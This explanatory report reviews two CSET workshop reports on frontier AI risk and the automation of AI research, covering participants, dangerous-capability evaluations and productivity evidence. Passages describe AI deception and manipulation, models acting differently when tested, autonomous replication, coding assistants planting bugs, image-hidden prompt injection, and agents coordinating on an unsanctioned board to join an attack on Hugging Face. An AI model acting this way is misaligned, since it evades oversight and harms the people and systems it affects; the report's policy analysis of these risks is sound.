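# CSET workshop reports on frontier AI risk and the automation of AI research

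## What are CSET's workshop reports, and who took part?

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is a policy research organisation at Georgetown University in Washington, D.C. Its staff study artificial intelligence, semiconductors and biotechnology for officials, legislators and their advisers. Much of their work uses data they gather themselves, such as translated Chinese military contracts. CSET also occasionally holds private discussions among people who build, study or oversee AI, and publishes accounts of what they said. *Skating to Where the Puck is Going* (Toner, Ji and colleagues, 2023) reports on a virtual roundtable about the risks of the next AI systems, which CSET held with the AI company Google DeepMind in July 2023. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a day-and-a-half closed-door workshop in July 2025 about using AI systems to improve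 AI systems.

### The vocabulary

*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Participants in the 2023 roundtable had no agreed definition, but their working one, which appears in Google DeepMind's *Pathways & Ideas*, was models "comparable to or slightly beyond the current cutting edge". A white paper from the same month used the term more narrowly, for highly capable models that could also have dangerous capabilities, as its authors later explained in Lawfare, a publication on law and security. A developer can dispute that its model meets this narrower definition, whereas some model always meets the working one.

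Toner and colleagues define *AI R&D* (research and development) as scientific and engineering work that improves the capabilities of AI systems, including data collection, new training methods, better chips and new tools for models to use. *AI R&D automation* is any use of AI that speeds up such work, and *full automation* means that AI systems drive the entire process. Using a coding assistant to find a bug faster already counts as AI R&D automation, so the finding that companies have begun to automate AI R&D is little evidence of how near full automation is.

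The idea behind the 2025 workshop dates back to at least 1964, when the British mathematician I. J. Good, a wartime colleague of Alan Turing, imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Good reasoned that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. He predicted that there would then "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion,'" and human intelligence "would be left far behind". He added the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

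Toner and colleagues use *intelligence explosion* for a process in which AI-driven improvements to AI build on one another at an accelerating pace and capabilities grow extremely fast. Good began with a machine already beyond human ability, whereas the workshop participants considered AI systems that take over a growing share of research tasks until people have none left. They disagreed mainly about whether this would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion, as Good had claimed for his machine.

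*Misalignment* is an AI system's pursuit of goals its developers did not want. Such goals might arise by accident in training, or a malicious actor might cultivate them. *Loss of control* is a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop AI systems. The two ideas often appear together. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, presents losing control of frontier AI as a prominent misalignment scenario. They are still distinct, because developers who can switch off a misaligned system have not lost control of it.

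### A think tank for security officials

CSET opened in early 2019 with $55 million over five years from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on risks from advanced AI, among other causes. The founding director, Jason Matheny, had led IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. CSET received further grants and put the total at more than $100 million for 2019 to 2025. By then it had over 50 full-time staff, and former employees worked at the National Security Council, at the White House science office and in Congress.

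Helen Toner, the first author of both reports, was on CSET's founding team. She became interim executive director on 2 September 2025, according to CSET's *Helen Toner Named Interim Executive Director*, some weeks after the workshop on AI R&D. She was still interim director when she testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee in April 2026. Her current CSET biography, *Helen Toner*, lists her as executive director.

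CSET is best known for its security research on China's chip supply chain. Toner told the 80,000 Hours podcast in November 2025 that CSET's early research identified chipmaking machinery as a choke point in that supply chain, and that export controls on the machinery followed. She described CSET as independent and "not primarily there to do advocacy". Its publications may assess which actions would serve security, but it does not lobby for them.

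### How such a report comes about

The 2023 roundtable was one of nine that Google DeepMind ran that year with civil-society partners, according to the company's *The Changing Landscape of AI*. Others dealt with food security, lifelong learning and the employment of people with disabilities, and each led to a written report. CSET also held workshops with the Center for a New American Security that summer on the design of regulation. CSET hosted the 2025 meeting without a company partner. The 2026 report lists six people as co-organisers or lead drafters, including two from outside CSET, Steve Newman of the Golden Gate Institute for AI and Saif Khan of the think tank Institute for Progress.

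The discussions were private, and the reports rarely attribute views to named participants. In one anecdote from the 2026 report, "a highly successful machine learning researcher" said that on well-chosen tasks AI models do in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours. Readers cannot find out who he is, which tasks he chose or how he checked the results. But anonymity lets people who could not speak on the record for their employers describe how they work.

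Participants who could help draft the 2026 report became co-authors, and Toner and colleagues thank six others who contributed to the discussion but "were unable to participate in the writing process". In its summary of the 2023 roundtable, CSET cautions that the themes do not necessarily reflect the views of either host organisation, and in *Summary of "Skating to Where the Puck is Going"* it applies the same caution to the recommendations. The 2026 report has no such disclaimer. It lists its authors' jobs, but nothing suggests that organisations such as Microsoft or the RAND Graduate School approved the text.

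### What "broad consensus" can mean

Toner and colleagues did not publish votes or a headcount for the 2025 workshop. They describe support for each view loosely, as "broad consensus", "most", "several" or "some". These words show that informed people held a view, and they rank views roughly by support. The co-authors also put their names to the wording, so presumably none of them found it badly wrong.

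The most consequential sentence of the 2026 report shows these limits. After noting "widely diverging views" on the likelihood of extreme scenarios, Toner and colleagues record a "broad consensus" that intelligence explosions are possible and warrant preparation now. Agreement that they are possible isn't very informative, because a participant who puts the chance at one in two and another who puts it at one in a thousand could both agree. Agreement about preparation is more informative, since someone could accept the possibility and still think preparation a waste of effort. But "broad consensus" doesn't rule out that some participants held that view.

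"Several" is even harder to interpret. In 2025, "several attendees" stressed the risk of AI systems that pursue misaligned goals, so more than one or two people took that risk seriously. But readers can't tell whether the others disagreed or just talked about other things, or whether those several attendees all came from organisations that exist to study that risk. In 2023, according to CSET, "several participants" thought that current arrangements may place too much responsibility for managing risk on industry. This could be a complaint about a burden if it came from company staff, but it would sound like a call for public oversight if it came from anyone else.

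### Who was in the room

*Exploring Risks at the AI Research Frontier* (2023), an article from the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), names as participants the same ten people who wrote the 2023 report. For 2025, the only publicly available names are those of 14 authors and the six people they thank.

| Background | July 2023 roundtable | July 2025 workshop |
|---|---|---|
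| CSET | Helen Toner, Jessica Ji, John Bansemer | Helen Toner, Kendrea Beers, Colin Shea-Blymyer, Evelyn Yee |
| AI companies | Lucy Lim, Matt Botvinick, Mikel Rodriguez (Google DeepMind); Ram Shankar Siva Kumar (Microsoft, also UC Berkeley) | Stephanie Ballard (Microsoft) |
| Government research | Court Corley (PNNL) | Kathleen Fisher (formerly DARPA, the US defence research agency) |
| Institutes and non-profits | Chris Painter (ARC Evals), Jess Whittlestone (Centre for Long-Term Resilience) | Steve Newman (Golden Gate Institute for AI), Saif Khan (Institute for Progress), Keller Scholl (RAND Graduate School), Peter Wildeford (Institute for AI Policy and Strategy), Ryan Greenblatt (Redwood Research), Thomas Larsen (AI Futures Project) |
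| Authors listed without an employer | none | Ashwin Acharya, Samuel Albanie |
| Thanked, not authors | none | Daniel Freeman, Jessica Ji, Jonas Sandbrink, Nicholas Carlini, Sayash Kapoor, Tammy Masterson |

Toner and colleagues write that people from frontier AI companies attended in 2025, but Ballard is the only author who lists such a company as an employer. The acknowledgements give no affiliations, so readers cannot tell from the report how many company staff contributed.

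Larsen co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which automated research leads quickly to AI far beyond human ability. Kapoor co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, which expects AI to spread and improve more slowly, as earlier technologies did. The 2026 report cites the two works as examples of the rival positions. Larsen is an author of the report, but Kapoor and his co-writer, Arvind Narayanan, are not. Greenblatt's employer, Redwood Research, works on the danger of misaligned AI. Prominent believers in fast, dangerous progress therefore helped write the report, but the best-known sceptic at the workshop did not.

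### Did the guest list shape the findings?

Concern about company influence is strongest for the 2023 meeting. Google DeepMind launched the series, co-hosted the meeting and sent three of the ten participants. One of its employees, Botvinick, also presented the material from which CSET took the five ways of extending AI systems listed in its summary, as a note in Google DeepMind's *Opportunities & Risks* acknowledges. In *Genesis of the Project*, the company wrote that it hoped the series would serve "policymakers' shaping of AI regulation".

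The meeting's proposals do not seem tailored to companies' interests, however. Participants wanted governments to have enough expertise to describe and carry out tests of AI models themselves, and they were open to requiring companies to test their systems and report dangerous capabilities. They also suggested reducing liability for companies that disclose problems responsibly, which developers would presumably welcome. DeepMind's role probably influenced which developments the participants discussed more than how strict their advice was.

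Toner had a conflict of interest on paper. In July 2023 she sat on the board of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI, a direct competitor of her co-host. The seat was unpaid and part-time, and CSET's *Funding Policy* requires staff to disclose outside obligations, with recusal as one possible remedy. That November she was one of four board members who voted to remove OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, which makes it hard to cast her as the company's advocate. The 2026 report does not single OpenAI out, though one could suspect Toner of bias against the company after the board fight. It mentions OpenAI's stated goal of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and takes its longest example of AI use from Anthropic, another developer. Toner was also one of ten authors in 2023 and one of 14 in 2026.

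CSET's funding could suggest bias in more than one direction. Its donors include Google.org, which gave between $1 million and $10 million, and Microsoft and Nvidia, which gave much less. Open Philanthropy has given far more than any of them. On its page about the founding grant, *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, it said that some of the most important risks from advanced AI came from accidents and unintended effects, and that it hoped policymakers would take them seriously. It also feared that CSET might draw regulators' attention too early. Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy before joining CSET. None of this shows that a donor influenced either report, and CSET's policy is to base its research agenda on questions from policymakers and its own staff.

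The influence of a shared assumption is harder to rule out than instructions from a donor. AI companies, foundations that fund work on AI risk, and researchers who study that risk all have reason to consider automated AI research very important, and people who think the subject is overblown are less likely to attend a day-and-a-half workshop on it. Participants' agreement that intelligence explosions deserve preparation now may partly reflect this selection.

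There was, however, an effort to bring in dissenting views. Newman had founded his institute to get people with contradictory forecasts talking to one another. In Second Thoughts' *Announcing the Golden Gate Institute for AI*, he admitted that he could not reconcile a projection of superintelligence in three years with one of human-level AI in thirty. Kapoor influenced a report he did not sign. Two of its three diagrams of how automation might unfold are adapted from one of his posts, and both show models in which human researchers remain closely involved. The workshop also led to an essay, co-written by Kapoor, on common ground between the two camps.

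Toner and colleagues found that participants with strong views fell into two clusters, one expecting rapid progress and the other an early plateau. A drawback of inviting leading proponents of both positions is that it tends to produce this pattern regardless of how opinion is distributed among AI researchers in general.

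## Which risks did the 2023 roundtable with Google DeepMind foresee?

The 2023 report takes its title from the ice hockey player Wayne Gretzky, who spoke of skating to where the puck is going to be. In a passage that Google DeepMind quotes, participants observed that most public discussion of AI's future was instead "anchored in current technologies" such as chatbots, with little sense of which capabilities would come next.

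Matt Botvinick of Google DeepMind presented five ways developers were already extending large language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots: multimodality, tool use, deeper reasoning and planning, better memory, and more interaction between AI systems. Participants broadly agreed that the models of 2023 were a step toward more capable ones within a few years, which was a cautious forecast given the work under way.

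### What each extension adds to the risk

A *multimodal* system takes in or produces more than one kind of material, such as text, images, audio or video. Developers convert pixels or sounds into tokens, the small units in which a language model processes text, according to CSET's *Multimodality, Tool Use, and Autonomous Agents*, an explainer from early 2024. Each new kind of input gives attackers another way to target the model, such as hiding instructions in a picture. PNNL, whose chief AI scientist took part in the roundtable, said multimodal and internet-connected systems could spread misinformation and increase exposure to attack.

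*Tool use* means that a model can act fairly autonomously on things outside itself, such as websites and a user's files. The model still only produces text, but a surrounding program, called scaffolding, carries out some of that text as commands. By early 2024, ChatGPT could add items to a grocery order, and a research system called ChemCrow let a language model send commands to robotic chemistry equipment. A user can ignore a chatbot's wrong answer, but a model with tools may already have acted on its mistake.

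*Deeper reasoning and planning* would let a model break a goal into steps, carry them out and adjust when something goes wrong. CSET explained that one obstacle was compounding errors. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability *p*, errors are independent, and a single error ruins the plan. A plan of *n* steps then succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. At 95% reliability per step, a 50-step plan succeeds about 8% of the time, and at 99% it succeeds about 61% of the time. A small improvement per step can turn a model that nearly always fails at long tasks into one that usually completes them, whether the task is booking travel or carrying out a cyberattack.

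A model with *memory* can store notes and retrieve them later. This lets it keep working on a task far too long to fit in its context window, the limited amount of text it can take into account at once.

CSET describes the remaining extension as interaction between AI systems, whereas Google DeepMind describes it as interaction between AI systems and users. CSET's version makes more sense as a forecast, because chatbots already interacted with users. If one model can delegate parts of a task to others, the group may be able to do things that no single model can, and testing each model separately could miss this.

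Some participants considered tool use the most worrying of the five extensions in the near term, because of the "wide array of potential actions it enables" and the high stakes and unpredictable results of those actions. There are two further reasons to agree with them. First, simple scaffolding was enough to let a model take actions, whereas reliable planning required a scientific advance. Second, tools make the other extensions more dangerous. A model that plans well but has no tools can only give its plan to a person to carry out. Manipulation is an exception, since it requires only conversation.

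### The five extensions in late 2026

All five are now ordinary features of leading AI systems. Reading images was new in 2023, and multimodality has since gone well beyond it. Google's Gemini 4 Neon processes spreadsheets, PDFs and images, according to EconoTimes' *Google introduces three Gemini 4 models in November AI update* (2026). Google's *Genie 4 is now available on the Gemini API* (2026) describes another model that generates interactive worlds with sound, which users can control in real time.

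Tool use has become routine. Real Python's *Tool use*, a reference page for programmers, lists web search, file editing, and control of desktops and browsers among the common tools. A shared standard, the Model Context Protocol, lets a model find and call tools on outside servers without a custom connection for each one. General-purpose agents can also operate robots, at least in simulation. *RoboARCade* (2026) tested agents that run in coding software on 22 simulated robot tasks. In one task, the agent had to place a plate in a laboratory machine, close the lid, secure the latch and turn a knob to start it. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did best overall.

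The same experiment shows progress in planning and memory. In early 2024, language models could not reliably work out the clicks needed to buy the cheapest flight between two cities. The agents in *RoboARCade* worked through tasks with several parts and could declare that they had finished. When an agent's record of its work grew too long for the context window, software condensed it so the agent could continue. Real Python also lists persistent memory as a common tool.

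Participants feared that interactions between AI systems could bring surprises, and this has since happened. In August 2026, the evaluation group METR found that hundreds of supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had joined a July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, after agents communicated on an unsanctioned message board.

Botvinick's list left out how closely the extensions would merge. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes an AI agent as a model that combines advanced reasoning with planning, memory and tool use to carry out complex work autonomously, which puts most of the 2023 list in one product. The Forum also warns that general-purpose AI and specialised biological tools may create greater risks together than either does alone.

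### The capabilities that worried participants

Besides the extensions that developers wanted to build, participants discussed harmful abilities that might come with them and that companies had begun to test for. CSET lists these abilities only briefly. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), a paper from two months before the roundtable, describes more fully what each might involve. Google DeepMind researchers led the paper, and Jess Whittlestone, who took part in the roundtable, co-wrote it.

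*Autonomous replication* is a model's ability to acquire resources, make copies of itself and adapt to new challenges. A model might earn money through online piecework or ransomware, then rent computers and run many more AI systems on them. Participants strongly encouraged policymakers to watch for this ability. ARC Evals, where another participant, Chris Painter, worked, had already tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude for it before their wider release.

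An AI system's knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons could help people who lack expertise, and in the most extreme scenario the system might devise new weapons. Offensive cyber operations include finding flaws in software, writing code to exploit them and avoiding detection afterwards. Shevlane and colleagues add that a coding assistant could insert subtle bugs for later use.

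*Manipulation and deception* require a model to predict how a person will react to a lie and to keep track of what it must conceal. Google DeepMind was developing a test for manipulation called "Make-me-say", a game in which the model has to lead an unsuspecting person to say a particular word in conversation.

*Long-term planning and error correction* are harder to treat as warning signs because developers were pursuing them deliberately. Planning is on both Botvinick's list of extensions and CSET's list of dangerous capabilities. A company can try to remove weapons knowledge from a model and still sell the model, but an agent built to complete long tasks needs to plan. The danger comes from combining planning with other abilities, and Shevlane and colleagues expected the riskiest scenarios to involve several dangerous capabilities at once.

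*Situational awareness* is a model's understanding of its own development, testing and deployment. It does no direct damage, but a model that can tell a test from real use can behave differently in each, which makes tests for all the other abilities less reliable.

Much of the list remains in use. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026), which organises test results around the European Union's code of practice for AI, has categories for weapons, cyber offence and loss of control, which includes deception.

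### Why evaluations were only a first step

CSET calls dangerous-capability evaluations "a productive first step" that can, at best, give early indications of some risks. Evaluators usually design a test around one risk, so they may miss a worrying ability outside its scope. A deeper difficulty is that harm also depends on a model's surroundings. The 2023 report gives two examples of this, both quoted by Google DeepMind, which lead to opposite errors.

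A model that gives correct instructions for making a chemical weapon may add little to the danger if the authorities strictly control the necessary chemicals, even though an evaluator would record a dangerous capability. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* later expressed the same idea as a ladder. Every attacker starts with some of the rungs, AI supplies others, and the attacker still needs the rest to do harm. On this view, evaluators should measure how much closer a model brings a particular kind of attacker to causing harm.

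This example is reassuring only as long as the controls on the chemicals work. A model that helped someone obtain the chemicals would provide the missing step. OpenAI and the outside experts who tested GPT-4 evidently considered this possible, because they checked whether it could buy certain compounds.

The other example is spear-phishing, which means sending fraudulent messages tailored to particular people. A model with a short context window cannot hold the details of thousands of targets, so an evaluator who tests it alone may conclude that it could not run a mass campaign. But an attacker could build a system that gives the model tools and memory. The model could then use existing software for the repetitive work, and save information to files and reread them when needed, so that no single step has to exceed the context window.

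The phishing error is the worse of the two for safety because it leads people to trust a dangerous system. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) identifies two premises behind many arguments that a model is safe. The first is that a model that does not show a capability in tests probably cannot do harm with it. The second is that evaluators will see precursors of a dangerous capability before the capability itself.

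Both premises can fail. Shevlane and colleagues point out that GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers discovered that it performed much better when prompted to reason in steps. Anyone who had tested it earlier would have underestimated it. Shevlane and colleagues also note that some abilities emerge only in larger models, so testing smaller ones may not reveal them in advance.

To reduce these problems, Shevlane and colleagues recommend testing models both with and without tools, studying their internal workings, and continuing to test after release. Company practice has since become more elaborate. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes assessments that usually combine a variety of tests in one domain with analysis of the results. Evaluators still cannot test a model with tools that do not yet exist.

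CSET still saw a use for imperfect tests, because a worrying result could trigger mandatory reporting and extra safeguards. Painter later described similar company policies in a talk titled *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*. Under these policies, a developer decides in advance which capabilities it is not yet prepared to handle safely, and applies stricter requirements to any model that reaches one of these thresholds. A false alarm wastes some of the company's time and money, but if the tests miss a capability, the stricter requirements are not applied.

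### Acting before there is proof

Google DeepMind distinguishes between when a capability first emerges and when it causes significant harm. In its account of the discussions, it treats the time of harm as more important for policy responses, but warns that societies are vulnerable if nobody watches for the capability. Between the two, officials could prepare by tightening controls on a chemical, for example, and companies could prepare by repairing software.

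That interval was visible in cybersecurity for a while. In January, the Federation of American Scientists (2026) reported on a discussion in which experts broadly agreed that attackers had so far made only incremental use of AI, because phishing, stolen passwords and known software flaws still worked well. Meanwhile, advances in reasoning, tool use and agency were expanding what was technically feasible.

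The interval can also be very short, and harm may come before a company releases a model. According to CSET's *AI Governance* page, Helen Toner argued in *Fortune* after the attack on Hugging Face that oversight must extend beyond pre-release testing to the advanced systems companies use internally. Shevlane and colleagues had raised the same concern in 2023, suggesting that even internal coding assistants might need testing before use.

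The roundtable's case for early action is that proof would come too late if the first clear demonstration of a capability were a serious attack. Toner and colleagues conceded that the concerns were speculative, since people had observed the capabilities "only" in "primitive forms". But they thought it irresponsible to wait for definite proof, given how severe the harm could be.

The capabilities existed in early form, and companies were spending money to improve several of them. This gave the roundtable a stronger basis for its argument than severity alone, which would justify action against any catastrophe that someone can imagine.

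One objection is that attention is scarce. The 2025 Brookings article *Are AI existential risks real* argues that policymakers and researchers should spend most of their time on more urgent AI problems. It addresses superintelligent AI that escapes human control, so the objection applies less well to spear-phishing or weapons instructions. The objection is also stronger against measures that take a lot of time than against those that take little, such as reporting test results.

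CSET's own *Regulating the AI Frontier*, based on workshops held the same summer, raised another objection. It found that no existing proposal for regulating frontier AI was ready to put into practice, and it warned that powerful companies might shape the rules to their own advantage. Someone could accept all of the roundtable's claims about risk and still conclude that a hasty law would be worse than no law.

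Since 2023, the objection that the roundtable's concerns were speculative has become much weaker, at least for tool use, planning and memory. This supports the roundtable's judgement about which capabilities to prepare for, but it does not show whether any particular rule's benefits would have outweighed its drawbacks.

### The missing capability

Shevlane and colleagues included "AI development" in their list of nine dangerous capabilities, meaning that a model could build new AI systems from scratch, adapt existing ones for dangerous tasks, or greatly increase the productivity of people who build potentially harmful AI. CSET's list leaves out AI development and political strategy but covers the other seven.

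Neither of CSET's summaries of the roundtable mentions AI systems that improve AI, and neither do the passages Google DeepMind quotes from the full report. The closest risk mentioned is autonomous replication, which would produce copies of a model rather than better models. At a minimum, CSET did not consider AI that improves AI important enough to include among its main messages for policymakers.

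Participants almost certainly knew of the idea, since Whittlestone had just co-written a paper that included it. More likely, they left it out because they were concentrating on the near term. Models could not yet reliably book a flight, so they did not seem likely to become AI researchers. Other lists of risks included the category. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, lists it alongside cyber offence and self-proliferation. By July 2025 CSET had changed its emphasis, and Toner and colleagues devoted a workshop to the capability that its earlier summaries had left out.

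## How much of AI research do AI systems already do?

Frontier AI companies already use their best models to help build better ones, according to participants in CSET's July 2025 workshop. Toner and colleagues write that each new generation of models takes on tasks that previously required people. How much this matters depends on the tasks, since current models are much better at some kinds of AI research work than at others.

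### The tasks that make up AI research

Most frontier AI companies have two main research roles. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret unexpected results, and decide which ideas deserve time and computing power. Research engineers write the code for experiments, keep it from crashing, fix bugs, make programs more efficient, and build datasets and simulated environments. The roles overlap, and Toner and colleagues found little data on how the work is divided between them.

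*Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) divides the work more finely, into six categories, based on interviews with eight AI researchers at companies, non-profits and universities. Owen wrote it for Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. Toner and colleagues sort the six categories by role.

| Category of work | Role | Typical tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Creating hypotheses | Research scientist | Proposing a new training method |
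| Designing experiments | Research scientist | Deciding what to compare and how |
| Running experiments | Research engineer | Writing code, fixing bugs, watching for crashes |
| Analysing results | Research engineer | Measuring how a change affected a model |
| Communication | Both | Explaining findings to colleagues |
| Studying other work | Both | Reading papers |

Toner and colleagues count analysis as engineering here, which is debatable because they also list interpreting unexpected results among scientists' tasks. If analysis often takes a scientist's judgement, then AI that automates engineering would cover less of the research process than the table suggests. The six categories leave out non-research work that a company needs, such as raising money, hiring, and buying and running computer hardware.

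Owen's interviewees considered hypotheses and planning vital, but from their descriptions, these seemed to take little time. Coding and debugging took much longer, even for senior researchers with management duties. AI that could do the engineering would therefore free up many hours, even if it contributed no research ideas.

Owen also asked interviewees what would change if AI could complete certain test tasks unaided. One task was to replace part of an existing model with a more efficient variant, retrain the model and measure its performance. An interviewee who had spent at least a month on such variants said that AI capable of this would automate 60% of their time. Another thought it would save "hours or days in a multi-month project". Six of the eight interviewees thought that AI capable of completing such tasks would automate a substantial fraction of their working hours, but six doubted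 that AI would be able to complete them soon.

The interviewees' forecasts for the next five years varied widely. Two expected AI agents to write code and run experiments from a researcher's description in ordinary language. Two others expected only a modest effect on AI research, and the other four fell in between. One interviewee called a productivity gain of 20% to 50% an extremely optimistic upper bound.

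They raised reliability as one of the obstacles. If an agent tries a method from a paper and reports that it failed, the method may be bad or the agent may have made a mistake, and a researcher who needs to know which has to check the work. On tasks like this, an agent that is usually right may save much less time than you would expect from its success rate.

### What participants reported in July 2025

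Coding was one of the areas where AI seemed most valuable in 2025, and many technical staff at frontier companies spent much of their time working with AI tools. According to an Anthropic publication quoted by Toner and colleagues, new data scientists at the company gave its coding agent, Claude Code, the entire codebase so that it could explain how the parts fitted together. Security engineers used it to trace faults during incidents and resolved problems three times as fast as by scanning the code by hand, which took 10 to 15 minutes.

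Anthropic sells Claude Code, so it has a reason to publish such examples. But Toner and colleagues write that private conversations, including some at the workshop, confirmed that the heavy use was real. This is good evidence that researchers use the tools a lot, but weaker evidence of how much the tools speed up their research.

The anecdote about tasks that took 30 minutes instead of hours has a similar limit, because the researcher was talking about "well-chosen" tasks. Someone who knows a model well will give it the work it does best, so his average saving was presumably smaller. Toner and colleagues think this skill at choosing tasks gives people at AI companies a real advantage. Those companies also tend to adapt their models to AI research, because their staff know that work best. Both advantages suggest that AI may help frontier researchers more than it helps other programmers.

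AI also does work without an engineer at a keyboard. In a technique called *LLM-as-a-judge*, a large language model evaluates the outputs of AI systems, a task that once required human judgement. Companies use this on a massive scale to filter training data, train models to behave safely and grade solutions to problems. People could not do most of this by hand at close to the same volume.

In another example, an employee of a frontier company said he was using internal AI tools to generate about a thousand reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated tasks where a model learns by trial and error from a score. He could not have made nearly as many by himself. The workshop report does not cover how many of the environments were sound or how much the next model gained from them. It would also be wrong to count all the time a thousand handmade environments would have taken as time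 saved by AI, since he would never have made that many by hand.

Researchers at AI companies often start using a new model before its public release. Outsiders who test only released models may therefore underestimate what AI contributes to research inside these companies.

### A trial in which AI slowed programmers down

The best-known experiment on AI and programming speed took place just before the workshop and gave a very different impression. METR ran it with AI tools from February to June 2025. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) describes a randomised trial with 16 programmers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects and had worked on their project for an average of five years.

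Each developer listed real tasks, such as bug fixes and new features, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether AI was allowed for that task. There were 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tools they liked, and most chose Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, together with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Becker and colleagues defined the effect of AI as

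S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI disallowed) − 1

so that a negative value means AI saved time. The developers had forecast −24%. Economists and machine-learning experts who received a description of the study predicted −39% and −38%. The measured result was +19%, with a confidence interval from +2% to +39%, so the tasks took longer when AI was allowed. After the trial, the developers still believed that AI had cut their time by 20%.

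Several features of the trial limit how far its results apply to AI companies. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code and had strict quality standards. The developers already knew the projects thoroughly, so an assistant had less to add. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before. A researcher who needs quick code for a new experiment works under different conditions, and Becker and colleagues caution that AI may well help in other settings.

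The trial casts more doubt on people's impressions of their own speed. The developers misjudged the effect of AI by about 40 percentage points and got its direction wrong. The researcher at the workshop could only estimate how long his tasks would have taken without AI, so he could have made the same kind of error. But an error of that size is too small to explain a drop from hours to 30 minutes, so AI probably did save him time on the tasks he chose.

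METR began a new version of the trial in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. The developers worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced the time returning developers took by 18%, with a confidence interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For the new developers, it estimated a 4% reduction, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference for either group.

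METR considers even these estimates unreliable, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back tasks they did not want to risk having to do without AI, and one developer finished none of the tasks where AI was not allowed. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people choosier. Developers who ran several agents at once struggled to say how long any one task had taken.

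The missing tasks were probably those where AI helped most, so METR believes the true saving was larger than its estimate. It thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than in early 2025, but it calls its data "only very weak evidence" of how much more. The developers' reluctance to work without AI also suggests that it helped them, although participants in the original study had liked AI tools that were slowing them down.

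In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported for METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

### AI-written code and faster progress

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2026 that AI was writing 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous autumn, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code*. Engineers still had to approve the code.

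Google nonetheless reported "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026). It found that AI was automating some components of the work while humans remained involved. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026), about 88% of code changes at Google DeepMind still needed a person to steer or contribute. The lab's internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, but Google DeepMind attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment.

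AI can write most of a team's code without making progress much faster. Suppose a team used to write 100 lines of code a day by hand. If AI now writes 75 of those lines and people write 25, the AI share is 75%, the output is the same and the team has saved some effort. If people still write 100 lines and AI adds 300, the share is again 75%, but the team has saved no effort and has four times as much code. The extra lines might be valuable experiments or wordier versions of programs that would have worked just as well. For this reason, Becker and colleagues avoided measuring productivity in lines of code.

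Some of the effort AI saves goes into checking its work. Hale (2026), in *AI agents are great at writing new code*, describes code review as the next bottleneck now that AI produces code faster. If a person has to understand each change before approving it, writing code faster can just lengthen the review queue. Experiments also take time and computing power to run, however quickly the code is written, and these slower steps limit the speed of the whole process.

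Another reason is that AI changes which tasks people choose to do. METR (2026) distinguishes gains in speed (how much longer the same tasks would have taken without AI) from gains in value (how much more useful work a person produces). Its example is a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard that would have taken much longer by hand but isn't important to the project.

Suppose this researcher used to spend a 40-hour week on experiments. With AI, the same experiments take 30 hours, and the researcher spends the other ten making dashboards that would have taken 80 hours by hand. The week's work would have taken 120 hours without AI, so the researcher could truthfully report working three times as fast. But if the dashboards are worth only as much as four hours of experiments, the week's work is worth just 10% more than before.

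METR found a smaller gap of this kind when it surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026. The median respondent reported a threefold gain in speed, but the median gain in value was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so the sample was not representative. Even the value figures may be too high. METR could check the public work of two people who reported very large gains, and it was confident that both had overstated them. Its own employees, who knew about the earlier trial, reported smaller gains than any other group.

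The same problem affects Anthropic's published surveys of its own staff. Anthropic surveyed fewer than 20 people each for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and 130 for Claude Mythos. METR suspects that respondents compared their time with how long the same tasks would have taken without AI, which would count all the time the dashboards would have taken as time saved. It recommends that companies ask about value, and that they ask managers or productivity researchers.

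The share of code that AI writes can also understate its contribution. A model that filters training data or grades another model's answers may improve the next system without writing any production code. A short piece of AI-written code could matter a great deal if it contains a better training method.

### Agents that run experiments

In November 2026, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave AI much more credit than the company had in October. According to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities and linked it to the lab's faster release schedule.

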